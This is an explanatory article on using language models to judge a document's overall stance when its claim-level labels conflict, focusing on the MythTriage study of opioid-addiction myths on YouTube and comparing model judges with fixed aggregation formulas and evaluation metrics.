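# Language models as judges of a document's overall stance when its claim labels conflict

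## From labels on single claims to one label for a document

Researchers who study misinformation often start with a list of known false claims and check documents, such as videos, news articles or social media posts, against it. For each claim, a person or a program records whether the document supports it, opposes it or does neither. Many projects then need one label for the whole document. That label is easy to choose if a video supports two of the claims and ignores the rest, but if it supports two and opposes two others, somebody has to weigh them. Some researchers now give that job to a large language model. Few studies test this step directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from similar tasks, such as asking a model to grade an answer against a list of criteria.

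A *claim label* is the label a document gets for one claim: supports, opposes or neither. The *overall stance* is the single label for the whole document across all the claims checked, and it takes the same three values. A *conflict case* is a document with at least one "supports" and at least one "opposes". A *judge* is a language model asked for a verdict, here the overall stance. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), "LLM-as-a-judge" originally meant giving a powerful model judging instructions so that it could evaluate the outputs of other models. Weighing how a YouTube video treats several medical claims is a fairly distant use of the same idea.

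### Stance and truth

*A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) adopts a widely used definition of stance detection, which is to classify the stance of a text's author towards a target as favour, against or neither. The target can be a person or a policy, but here it is always a claim. Stance differs from sentiment, which *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes as general emotional tone. A furious video about a clinic that refuses to prescribe methadone has a negative tone throughout, and it may still oppose the myth that methadone is just another addiction.

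Stance detection reveals an author's point of view but not whether the claim is correct, as *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* (2022) points out. Someone else has to judge that, usually a fact-checker or a medical body. In *TrustMap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify the stance of 136,040 tweets towards 2,216 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Among the tweets about false claims, about 57% treated the claim as true and about 35% disputed it. Among the tweets about true claims, 30% disputed them. The label "opposes" can therefore mark a tweet that corrects a false claim or one that wrongly disputes a true claim.

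If a list mixed true claims with false ones, two "supports" labels on the same video could mean opposite things, and combining them into an overall stance would be close to meaningless. A list of only false claims avoids this problem. *MythTriage* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of eight myths about opioid addiction to label YouTube videos, so "supports" always means that the video promotes a myth.

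### Why label claim by claim

"Does this video support the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism?" is much easier to answer consistently than "Is this video accurate?" *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) splits the work further by having annotators first decide whether a particular fact-checked claim is present in an article, and then what stance the article takes towards it. They needed an additional annotator for only 8.57% of the decisions about presence and 6.94% of those about stance.

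Platform rules often take a similar form. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* prohibits broad categories of content and gives specific claims as examples, such as that the HPV vaccine causes paralysis and that chemotherapy is never effective. Claim labels are also useful in themselves. They can show a health agency planning a campaign which myth is spreading, which a single label per video would hide.

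### Why one label is wanted anyway

Counting is the most common reason. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) estimates how much of what people see on six large platforms is false or misleading. Fact-checkers in four countries put each sampled post into one category, and the prevalence for a platform is then

$$P = \frac{N_{\text{misinfo}}}{N_{\text{misinfo}} + N_{\text{credible}} + N_{\text{unverifiable}}} \times 100.$$

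This came to about 12% for YouTube and 25% for TikTok. The figures have legal weight because the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation has been a benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act since July 2025, and the Code's framework calls for indicators of this sort. In the formula, each post adds one to a single count. A post that debunks one myth and spreads another cannot be split between counts, so someone has to choose where it goes. Science Feedback's definition largely settles the choice, because its misinformation category covers content "stating or clearly implying" a false or misleading claim that may cause public harm. Taken literally, this means one such claim puts a post in the category, whatever else the post contains.

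Audits of search engines and recommendation systems also need a number for each document. In an audit of election misinformation on YouTube, *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) scores a video +1 if it supports the misinformation, −1 if it opposes it and 0 otherwise, and gives higher-ranked videos more weight. Suppose three results have weights 3, 2 and 1, the second video is neutral and the third opposes the misinformation. The weighted average is (3 + 0 − 1)/6, or about 0.33, if the top video is labelled as supporting the misinformation, and (−3 + 0 − 1)/6, or about −0.67, if it is labelled as opposing it. When the top video's claim labels conflict, its overall label is debatable, yet that label determines whether the results page is scored as leaning towards misinformation or against it.

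Ranking works similarly. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes an entry in a shared test for search engines. The system predicts each document's stance on a health question and orders the documents by how that stance relates to the correct answer.

Platforms also have to act on whole documents. YouTube's policy prohibits particular claims, but YouTube removes the whole video. It may make an exception when a video adds countervailing views from medical experts or aims to dispute the misinformation, so a moderator who finds a prohibited claim still has to judge the video as a whole. Facebook and Instagram use a graded scale. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, the rating "Partly False" can apply to a mix of true and false key claims in which the false ones "do not predominate", and one example is a video with many key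 claims. Meta gives no formula for deciding whether false claims predominate. According to its *How fact-checking works*, which covers countries outside the United States, Meta dramatically reduces the distribution of posts rated "False" and reduces that of "Partly False" posts to a lesser extent.

### A twelve-minute video

Doctors treat opioid use disorder, the medical name for opioid addiction, with medications such as methadone and buprenorphine, which are themselves opioids. Suppose someone posts a 12-minute video about this treatment, and annotators check it against the eight myths from Jung and colleagues.

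| Content | Minutes | Claim label |
|---|---|---|
| "Medication merely replaces one drug with another" | 7 | opposes |
| "Addiction is self-imposed" | 2 | opposes |
| "The goal is abstinence" | 1 | supports |
| "Detoxification is effective" | 0.5 | supports |
| "Medication should be brief" | 0.5 | supports |
| Neutral material | 1 | – |
| Three further myths | 0 | neither, for each |

The video opposes two myths and supports three, so it is a conflict case. It supports more myths than it opposes, but it spends nine minutes opposing them and only two supporting them. Neither measure accounts for harm, and the shortest segments may be the dangerous ones. A viewer who acts on the half-minute about detoxification could stop taking a medication that was preventing a relapse.

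The claims also depend on one another. The video could be read as a defence of medication with some careless remarks at the end. It could also be read as having one consistent message, that medication is respectable as a short bridge to taking no opioids at all, in which case the three supporting segments are the conclusion that the first nine minutes lead up to. The claim labels are the same under both readings. The title, the order of the segments and the speaker's tone might help to choose between them, but the example doesn't specify any of these.

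The choice of label also depends on its purpose. Someone asking what the speaker believes, someone asking what viewers will take away, and someone deciding whether to remove the video could reasonably choose three different labels.

### From claim labels to a verdict

Before a judge gives a verdict on a video like this, people or models label its claims, and a mechanical test checks whether the document has both a "supports" and an "opposes" label. Documents without both need no judge, because at most one side is present. A wrong claim label can already cause an error at this stage, by creating a conflict that isn't there or hiding a real one.

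When a document's claim labels conflict, researchers might show the judge the labels alone, add the excerpts behind them, or include the full transcript. They also write instructions on how to weigh this material, though some instructions are meant to avoid the need for weighing. In a related task, where the verdict concerns truth and not stance, *Fact-check?* (2026) has the AI search engine Perplexity decide whether a post's *central* claim is true and disregard loose wording or rounded figures around it. This suits a post with one main assertion, but a video built around five claims may have no central claim, or people may disagree about which one is central.

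The language model then judges the document's overall stance. A fixed rule could instead compute the stance from the claim labels, without using the model's judgment.

Several published systems use a similar chain, though none matches this task exactly. The closest on the document side is probably *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025). They collected 2,000 Korean news articles with human stance labels for each article and for 21,650 segments, such as headlines, opening paragraphs and quotations. They note that these segments can conflict, especially when an article tries to present several sides. In their method, one model labels the segments and another uses those labels to infer the article's stance, which did better than the existing methods they compared it with. But each article concerns a single issue, so labeling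 it doesn't require deciding whether one myth matters more than another.

*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) starts from one health claim instead of one document, retrieves many articles about the claim and labels each as supporting or refuting it. If the articles mostly agree, a majority vote decides the verdict. If their agreement score falls below a threshold, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. This is the same split between a simple rule for easy cases and a judge for conflicts, but here the judge must decide whether a claim is true, which depends on facts outside the documents. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) breaks one claim into sub-claims, gets a verdict on each and uses a language model to combine them. It leaves comparing that model with fixed rules to future work.

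### Checking the verdicts against people

The last step is to have people label some of the same documents and compare their labels with the model's. Three measures are common, and a small example shows why one is not enough. Suppose people have labelled ten conflict cases, eight as opposing and two as supporting, with "neither" left out to keep the arithmetic short. Judge A answers "opposes" every time. Judge B gets seven of the eight opposing videos right and one of the two supporting ones.

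*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the human labels. Both judges match the labels on eight of ten videos, so both score 0.80, although Judge A would have given the same answers without any input.

*Macro F1* exposes the difference. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the documents with that human label that the judge finds. F1 combines the two:

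$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For "opposes", Judge A has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. It identifies no "supports" documents, so its F1 for that label is 0 by convention, and its average is 0.44. Judge B scores 0.875 for "opposes" and 0.5 for "supports", an average of 0.69.

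*Cohen's kappa* takes the observed agreement $p_o$ and subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Judge A always answers "opposes" and people do so 80% of the time, so its chance agreement with them is 0.80, the same as its observed agreement, and its kappa is 0. Judge B's chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

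| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Judge B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Real data show the same gap between accuracy and macro F1. When Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on claim labels for the myth that the herbal drug kratom is a safe alternative to opioids, it reached an accuracy of 0.92 but a macro F1 of only 0.68. About nine in ten of the videos neither supported nor opposed the myth. Pangtey and colleagues recommend macro averages for uneven classes like these, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports kappa alongside accuracy in its tests of judges. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds that people who validate judges still rely heavily on exact match, which amounts to accuracy.

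Macro F1 is also unstable when a label is rare. If Judge B had labeled the second supporting video correctly too, that one document would have raised its macro F1 from 0.69 to 0.87. In all three measures, the human label counts as the right answer. Researchers can also compute kappa between two people, and they probably should for documents like the 12-minute video, because if two careful people disagree about the label, the judge's score depends on whose label the researchers keep.

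## A study that used a model to settle conflicting labels on YouTube videos

MythTriage is the clearest published case of a language model settling conflicting claim labels, and it is the source of the myths in the example of the 12-minute video. Jung and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. To measure how often YouTube's search results and recommendations support myths about opioid addiction, they needed one label per video. Resolving the conflicts was a small part of the project, and they describe it in about a page of an appendix, in much less detail than the labelling of single myths.

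The researchers started from 73 popular searches on eight topics, including fentanyl, heroin, methadone and kratom. For each search they took the top ten results under each of four sorting options, which gave 2,893 results containing 1,776 different videos. They then followed YouTube's recommendations from those videos, taking the top four each time and going five steps deep, and collected 164,085 different videos this way. Most of these have little to do with opioids. At the fifth step, fewer than 2% of the recommended videos supported or opposed the myths.

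### Eight myths and 310 expert-labelled videos

Five of the myths come from an earlier review in which public health experts identified common myths in posts on four online platforms. Jung and colleagues added three more from clinical sources.

A random sample of search results would have contained many irrelevant videos, so the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o guess a label for each video and picked 310 videos spread evenly across the guesses. Six clinical researchers who study substance use labelled each one for all eight myths, producing 2,480 claim labels. All six labelled the first 20 videos, three labelled each of the next 80, and two labelled each of the remaining 210. Their agreement was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that allows the number of raters to vary. When they disagreed, the first author watched the video and chose the label.

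The experts first gave each video one label for its stance towards opioid myths. If that label was "supports" or "opposes", they then listed the myths involved. The experts' first label looks a lot like an overall stance and could have been used to check the labels that came later, but Jung and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Labelling one myth at a time

The researchers tested ten language models on each myth separately. Each model read a video's title, description, transcript and tags, and returned a label, short excerpts and a justification. GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 of 0.82 to 0.87 depending on the myth, when given five worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised its macro F1 by 0.04 to 0.25.

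Running GPT-4o on all the recommended videos would have meant about 1.3 million labels, at an estimated cost of $21,800. Jung and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, DeBERTa, on GPT-4o's labels for the 1,466 search videos that the experts had not labelled. DeBERTa labels the routine cases and passes a case to GPT-4o when its confidence is low or when it has predicted a label on which it did badly in validation. GPT-4o handled 5.4% of the labels for the recommended videos, and the estimated cost fell to about $1,280.

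The table shows the number of videos the experts labelled as opposing or supporting each myth, and each system's macro F1 against the experts' labels.

| Myth | Opposes | Supports | GPT-4o | DeBERTa | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication merely replaces one drug with another | 94 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Addiction is self-imposed, not a treatable disease | 118 | 61 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
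| The goal of treatment is abstinence from all opioids | 92 | 79 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Only certain kinds of people are vulnerable | 50 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Physical dependence is the same as addiction | 60 | 42 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Detoxification is effective | 97 | 69 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Medication should be brief | 59 | 66 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Kratom is a safe, non-addictive alternative | 9 | 19 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

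DeBERTa can miss conflicts because it reads only the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a video's text, which probably covers the first few minutes of speech. If the three supporting segments in the 12-minute video all came at the end, DeBERTa would not read them, and the video would appear only to oppose myths unless DeBERTa passed the myths those segments support to GPT-4o.

### From eight labels to one

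At this point every video has eight claim labels. Jung and colleagues then apply a fixed rule:

1. A video with at least one "supports" and no "opposes" gets the overall stance "supports".
2. A video with at least one "opposes" and no "supports" gets "opposes".
3. A video with eight "neither" labels gets "neither".
4. A person or a model decides the conflict cases.

The rule left 63 conflict cases in the search data (about 3.5% of the videos) and 193 in the recommendation data (about 0.1%). Two authors labelled all 63 from the search data. One author then labelled a random 63 of the 193 recommended videos, and GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, labelled the other 130.

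A model decided about half of the conflict cases, all of them in the recommendation data. The model's decisions therefore don't affect the study's best-known figure, that nearly 20% of search results support myths. That figure does depend on how two people resolved 63 difficult videos.

The rule also treats brief remarks unevenly. A video that supports one myth in passing and takes no position on the other seven counts as supporting myths. The emphasis on each part matters only if the video also opposes one of the other myths, which makes it a conflict case.

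### The judge's prompt

In their prompt, Jung and colleagues tell the model to act as a public health expert who knows the common myths about opioid addiction. They then give it the video's title, description, transcript and tags, along with the eight claim labels and the excerpts and justifications that GPT-4o produced for them. They also note that some excerpts and justifications may be missing, probably because DeBERTa returns only a label.

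Four guidelines follow, which in substance are these:

1. Do not simply count myths. A video may support more myths than it opposes and still oppose them overall, if the opposing content is central to its message.
2. Evaluate how prominent each myth is, and the tone and framing the video gives it.
3. Consider context. One myth that the video opposes clearly and persuasively may outweigh others that it mentions briefly. Consider harm to public health too: a video that rejects the kratom myth but promotes going "cold turkey", which means stopping opioids abruptly, should count as supporting myths.
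4. Reason holistically about what the video communicates, without relying only on the claim labels. For example, a video that blames people's bad actions on their morals leans towards supporting myths, and one that blames the addiction leans towards opposing them.

These are close to the criteria that the human reviewers used, and they include the same kratom example. That example is slightly garbled, because the prompt gives "Kratom is addictive" as the myth that the video negates, when the myth is that kratom is *not* addictive. A capable model can probably work out what the writers meant.

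The guidelines have no weights or order of priority, and they favour different answers for the 12-minute video. The first guideline rules out counting, and prominence favours "opposes". But one of the supporting segments promotes detoxification, which is very close to the prompt's example of a harm that should decide the matter, so the harm guideline favours "supports". A judge could therefore follow the prompt faithfully and give either answer. In the prompt's illustrations, both cases about prominence end in "opposes" and the one about harm ends in "supports". Jung and colleagues did not measure how much each guideline affects the verdicts.

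The prompt includes an instruction, after the guidelines, to "be conservative" with the label "neither" because these videos have already received both supporting and opposing labels. This discourages the model from avoiding a difficult choice, but it also leaves a balanced video without a good label. The prompt defines "neither" as neutral or irrelevant content, and a video that argues strongly for one myth and against another is not neutral or irrelevant. Since there is no "mixed" label, the model has to pick a side or apply "neither" more broadly than the prompt defines it.

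Two features of the judge's setup may also affect the results. Its prompt has no worked examples beyond the short illustrations in the guidelines, whereas the prompt for labelling single myths included five, which helped GPT-4o a great deal. The judge also has to answer in a fixed format that puts the label before the excerpts and the justification. GPT-4.1 writes its answer from left to right without a separate stage of reasoning, so if it follows the format, it produces the label before any argument. The justification may still be a fair account of the video, but it can't change the label.

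### How far two people agreed

Two authors independently labeled the 63 search videos, watching each one in full and reading GPT-4o's excerpts and justifications for every myth. After 32 videos, their Cohen's kappa was 0.347, which by a common convention counts as only fair agreement. They discussed their differences at length, agreed on a label for each of those videos, and then labeled the other 31, with a kappa of 0.688.

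If the two reviewers would have agreed half the time by chance, these numbers mean that they agreed on about two-thirds of the first batch and five-sixths of the second. The batches were so small that the improvement reflects only a few videos, and some of it could be luck. But the discussion plausibly helped, since "overall stance" is vague until people have argued over some cases.

The two authors who acted as reviewers often disagreed at first, even though both knew the project and the myths well, had the same notes and had watched the same videos. The experts' agreement on single myths was much higher, at 0.76, although that figure uses a different measure and a different set of videos. Some of what the two reviewers learned from each other may also be a shared convention, such as how much weight to give to harm, that another careful pair might have settled differently.

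Based on the second kappa, one author labelled the 63 recommended videos alone. Of the human labels for the 126 videos, two people therefore settled 32 after frequent disagreement and 31 after better agreement, while the other 63 rest on one person's judgement. As far as the appendix describes, the clinical researchers who labelled the individual myths took no part in this step, although clinical knowledge arguably matters most when weighing one myth's harm against another's.

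### The judge's scores

Jung and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on those 126 videos and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels. The last column shows weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label in proportion to how common that label is.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

On 126 videos, an accuracy of 0.93 means 117 matches and 9 errors. GPT-4o made 23 errors.

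GPT-4.1's macro F1 is 0.14 lower than its accuracy, which suggests that it did much worse on at least one uncommon label. It matters a lot which label that was, but Jung and colleagues don't break down the results by label. The two breakdowns below are invented, and each reproduces all three of GPT-4.1's published scores.

| Breakdown | Label | Human labels | Judge's labels | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
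| A | supports | 40 | 40 | 37 | 0.93 |
| A | opposes | 81 | 83 | 78 | 0.95 |
| A | neither | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| B | supports | 13 | 8 | 7 | 0.67 |
| B | opposes | 109 | 114 | 107 | 0.96 |
| B | neither | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

In breakdown A, the judge finds 37 of the 40 supporting videos and is weak only on "neither". In breakdown B, it finds 7 of 13, so it misses nearly half of the myth-promoting videos that the study was meant to count. Always answering "opposes" would give an accuracy of 0.64 in A and 0.87 in B, so the judge's 0.93 is a large improvement in A and a modest one in B. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human labels would be 0.85 in A and 0.66 in B.

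A is probably closer to the truth. Across all search results, 20% support myths and 30% oppose them, a much more even split than 13 to 109. The prompt also discourages "neither", while the appendix mentions no such restriction on the human reviewers, so the judge could easily go wrong on "neither". But this is a guess, and checking it would require a table comparing the judge's verdicts with the human labels.

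The human reviewers must have labelled at least one conflict case as "neither", and the judge must have agreed with them at least once, because the published macro F1 of 0.79 would otherwise be impossible. If the human labels and the judge's verdicts had included only "supports" and "opposes", nine errors in 126 could have given a macro F1 of 0.78 or 0.80, but not 0.79. With three labels, the macro F1 could not have exceeded 0.67 if the judge had failed completely on any one of them.

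### Weak points in the comparison

The human reviewers and the judge both saw GPT-4o's excerpts and justifications. People and models tend to drift towards a score or label they have already seen, an effect known as anchoring. If GPT-4o misread a video but justified its reading persuasively, it could have led the reviewers and the judge to the same wrong answer, which would have counted as a success in the comparison. Having a few people label the same videos without GPT-4o's notes would have shown how much the notes influenced the results.

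The reviewers watched the videos, but the judge had only text, which put it at a disadvantage in evaluating tone, as the second guideline requires. A transcript can make a sarcastic remark look sincere. GPT-4.1 still matched 117 of the 126 labels. This could mean that the text usually contains enough to decide, or that the reviewers relied heavily on the written notes, and the study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

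The 126 test videos also differ from the 130 videos that the judge went on to label. Half of the test videos came from the search data, where experts or GPT-4o had supplied the claim labels. The 130 all came from the recommendation data, where DeBERTa supplied most of the labels, without excerpts. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because the system passes uncertain cases to GPT-4o, and "supports" and "opposes" labels are probably over-represented among those cases. Still, the 63 recommended videos are the more relevant half of the test, and Jung and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

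They chose GPT-4.1 because it did better than GPT-4o on the 126 videos, then reported its score on the same videos. Choosing a model this way tends to inflate its score, though with only two candidates and a gap of 14 errors, the effect is probably slight. It would be a bigger problem if they had also revised the prompt using these videos. They don't describe a separate set of videos for developing the prompt, and its criteria are the ones the reviewers applied to half of the test set. If the kratom example came from one of those videos, the prompt contained the answer for at least one test video.

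Several informative experiments are missing from the appendix:

- There is no run without the four guidelines, or with only some of them, so their contribution is unknown.
- There are no repeated runs. For labelling single myths, Jung and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, a setting that makes a model's answers fairly stable but not identical from run to run. They don't report how often the judge would have changed its mind.
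- There is no comparison with counting. A script that picked whichever side had more claim labels would have cost nothing, and its score on the 126 videos would show how many of GPT-4.1's 117 matches needed a language model at all.

The lack of a counting baseline is perhaps the most serious gap. The first guideline and the human reviewers' decision to assess the overall message are both based on the assumption that counting gives the wrong answer often enough to matter. That may be true, but the published results don't show how often a count and a careful reading disagree.

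### Later studies

No later study seems to have rerun this step with a newer model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both several generations old, and a current model might well make fewer than nine errors. That would prove only a limited amount because the human labels are themselves uncertain. Agreement between two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.688 at best, so a model that matched every label would partly be matching one person's habits.

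*RELIANCE* (2026) tests models on a related task, using videos about reproductive health. It asks them whether a whole video contains misinformation and, separately, about one specific claim in it. Most of the models did far worse on whole videos, although Gemini 2.5 Flash kept most of its performance. This supports the decision in MythTriage to label the myths one at a time before asking for a verdict. It is also a reason for some caution about the fourth guideline, which tells the judge to return to the video as a whole. But the models in *RELIANCE* had no claim labels, so a judge that has eight of them may not show the same drop.

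*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok searches about breast cancer, doesn't use claim labels. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and much newer OpenAI model, directly labels each video as containing misinformation or not, and its kappa with human labels was 0.75 on a sample of 50. This task is simpler than judging an overall stance, because one false claim is enough for a video to count as misinformation. The audit also uses only one screenshot from each video, so it can miss claims that appear earlier or later, including a correction.

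Rerunning the MythTriage judge should be fairly easy, because Jung and colleagues have released their code and data, their appendix gives the full prompt, and there are only 256 conflict cases. But they share video IDs instead of transcripts, so anyone repeating the test has to fetch the transcripts from YouTube again, and some videos may no longer be there.

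## Fixed rules compared with a model's judgement

The obvious alternative to a model judge is a short script that applies a formula to the claim labels. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer for the same labels. Jung and colleagues didn't try one on their conflict cases, and nobody else seems to have published a direct comparison. But it is easy to work out what stance the common formulas would assign to a given video, and several studies of related tasks compare formulas with language models.

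### Four rules applied to the 12-minute video

For each claim $k$, let $s_k$ be +1 if the document supports the claim, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it does neither. A *majority count* adds these numbers up:

$$S_{\text{count}} = \sum_k s_k.$$

A positive total gives the label "supports", a negative total gives "opposes", and a tie needs a separate rule. The 12-minute video about opioid medication supports three myths and opposes two, so its total is +1 and its label is "supports".

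The count's result depends on how the list divides the subject into myths. The three supported myths (that the goal is abstinence, that detoxification is effective and that medication should be brief) overlap a good deal, since each encourages people to stop taking the medication. If the list had merged them into one, the same video would have supported one myth and opposed two, and the result would have been "opposes".

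Under the rule *any support decides*, a document gets "supports" if $s_k = +1$ for at least one claim. Science Feedback's definition of misinformation amounts to this rule if taken literally. The rule suits someone who wants to find every video that spreads a myth, but it gives all conflict cases the same verdict, because each has a "supports" label by definition, however long the video spends on the other side.

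A *weighted sum* lets some labels count for more than others. Suppose the weight of each label is the number of minutes $m_k$ that the video spends on the claim, multiplied by a harm weight $w_k$:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k |s_k|}.$$

The denominator keeps $S$ between −1 and +1. The video has 2 supporting minutes and 9 opposing ones, so if every harm weight is 1, $S = (2 - 9)/11 \approx -0.64$ and the verdict is "opposes".

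Now suppose that the detoxification myth alone gets a harm weight $w$, to reflect the danger of acting on it. The supporting side becomes $1.5 + 0.5w$ and the opposing side stays at 9. The verdict changes to "supports" when

$$1.5 + 0.5w > 9, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 15.$$

Someone therefore has to decide whether a minute promoting detoxification matters more than fifteen times as much as a minute on the other myths. A weight of fifteen may not be extreme for advice that could lead to a fatal overdose. The threshold also depends on the rest of the formula. If the harm weight multiplies the plain count instead of the minutes, the two sides total $2 + w$ and 2, and any positive weight gives "supports".

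The fourth rule adds a *threshold* $\tau$. The verdict is "supports" if $S \geq \tau$, "opposes" if $S \leq -\tau$, and "uncertain" in between. "Uncertain" isn't one of the three values of the overall stance, so a person or a judge has to decide those cases. With a threshold of 0.7, one side needs at least 85% of the total weight to win. The 12-minute video is "uncertain" by count, with a score of (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, and also by minutes. It stays "uncertain" for every harm weight from about 0.2 up to 99. With a threshold of 0.6, weighting by minutes alone gives "opposes".

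| Rule | Supporting side | Opposing side | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority count | 3 | 2 | supports |
| Majority count, three overlapping myths merged | 1 | 2 | opposes |
| Any support decides | 3 | ignored | supports |
| Minutes | 2 | 9 | opposes |
| Minutes, harm weight of 20 for detoxification | 11.5 | 9 | supports |
| Minutes, threshold of 0.7 | 2 | 9 | uncertain |

Every row involves a value choice. Counting gives all the myths equal weight, and "any support decides" counts missing a myth as a worse error than mislabelling a mostly accurate video. Using minutes gives a dangerous minute the same weight as a harmless one unless someone adds a harm weight. A judge that weighs prominence against harm also makes a value choice but doesn't state it. If it labels this video "opposes", nobody can tell whether it in effect set the harm weight below 15 or failed to account for the half-minute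 about detoxification. When the weight is written in a formula, a clinician can see the number 15 and object to it.

### Written weights and real influence

Even a written weight can mislead when the claim labels come as confidence scores instead of plain categories. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied this problem in rubric scoring, where a judge grades an answer on a list of criteria and a program averages the grades. They write the judge's score on criterion $k$ as

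$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

Here $Y_k$ is 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, $a_k$ is the average score of answers that fail it, $\Delta_k$ is how much higher the average score is for answers that meet it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. A criterion with weight $w_k$ so influences the total in proportion to $w_k \Delta_k$. Suppose a model's average score for the detoxification myth rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a video supports it, but its average score for the abstinence myth rises only from 0.3 to 0.7. Detoxification then has twice the influence of abstinence, even though their weights are equal.

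Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that all the gaps were equal, and this made the results worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups that the total ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because stretching a small gap also stretches the noise around it. Reducing each score to yes or no before averaging lowered the share to 31.4%. Yes-or-no scores produce many ties, which sharply lower results on this measure. Ties would be less of a problem for a three-way label on a single document, but a count over eight myths can easily end in a tie too.

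### Asking the model to do the adding

Researchers can give a model all the criteria and ask for one score instead of writing a formula. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches while training a small language model on medical and scientific questions. Many such questions have no answer that a program can check, so a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question. A judge used these criteria to grade the small model's answers, and the grades guided its training.

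In what they call *explicit aggregation*, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. They set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the answer together with all the criteria and their importance categories, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. It has no numerical weights to apply. The weighted sum for the 12-minute video is a form of explicit aggregation. The judge in MythTriage is closer to the implicit kind, although it starts from finished claim labels and has to give a category instead of a score.

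Models trained with implicit aggregation performed best overall. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weighted sums give more control but "can be brittle", and they leave the choice to the user. Their most prominent figures, relative gains of up to 31% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a scientific one, compare implicit aggregation with a judge that had no criteria. They are good evidence for giving a judge a list of criteria, but they don't measure the advantage of implicit aggregation over a fixed weighted sum.

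It's also unclear where that advantage comes from. The judge looks at one criterion at a time under explicit aggregation and at all of them together under implicit aggregation, so the comparison changes both how the judge reads the answer and how the parts are combined. The outcome measured was also the quality of the model after training, and a score can be useful for training without agreeing best with people on individual answers.

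### Whether better weights help

If weighted sums are brittle, better weights might fix them. Two studies from October 2026 tested this on pairs of answers, where a good method gives the higher score to the answer people prefer. Their results seem at first to conflict.

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining the same judgements on the same criteria. Their plain method rates each criterion's importance from 1 to 5 and takes the weighted average. It picked the preferred answer about 73% of the time with either of two judges. Using a hierarchy of criteria, a different weighting scheme, or both changed accuracy by between -1.67 and +0.27 percentage points. They conclude that the choice of criteria matters more than the method of combining them.

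Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, started from equal weights and found more room for improvement. Their method has a model compare the criteria two at a time:

1. For each pair, the model says which criterion matters more for the question. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counts only if both answers agree.
2. Each preference becomes a fixed ratio $\alpha$ in a table of comparisons. If criterion $i$ beats criterion $j$, the table has $a_{ij} = \alpha$ and $a_{ji} = 1/\alpha$. Where there is no preference, both entries are 1.
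3. The weights are the principal eigenvector of the table, which is the set of weights whose ratios fit the comparisons as a whole.
4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much (say, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the model goes through all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view.

Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. The largest gain was from 0.720 to 0.762, a relative increase of 5.79%, and the smallest was from 0.805 to 0.818. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and the tolerance for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may inflate the figures slightly.

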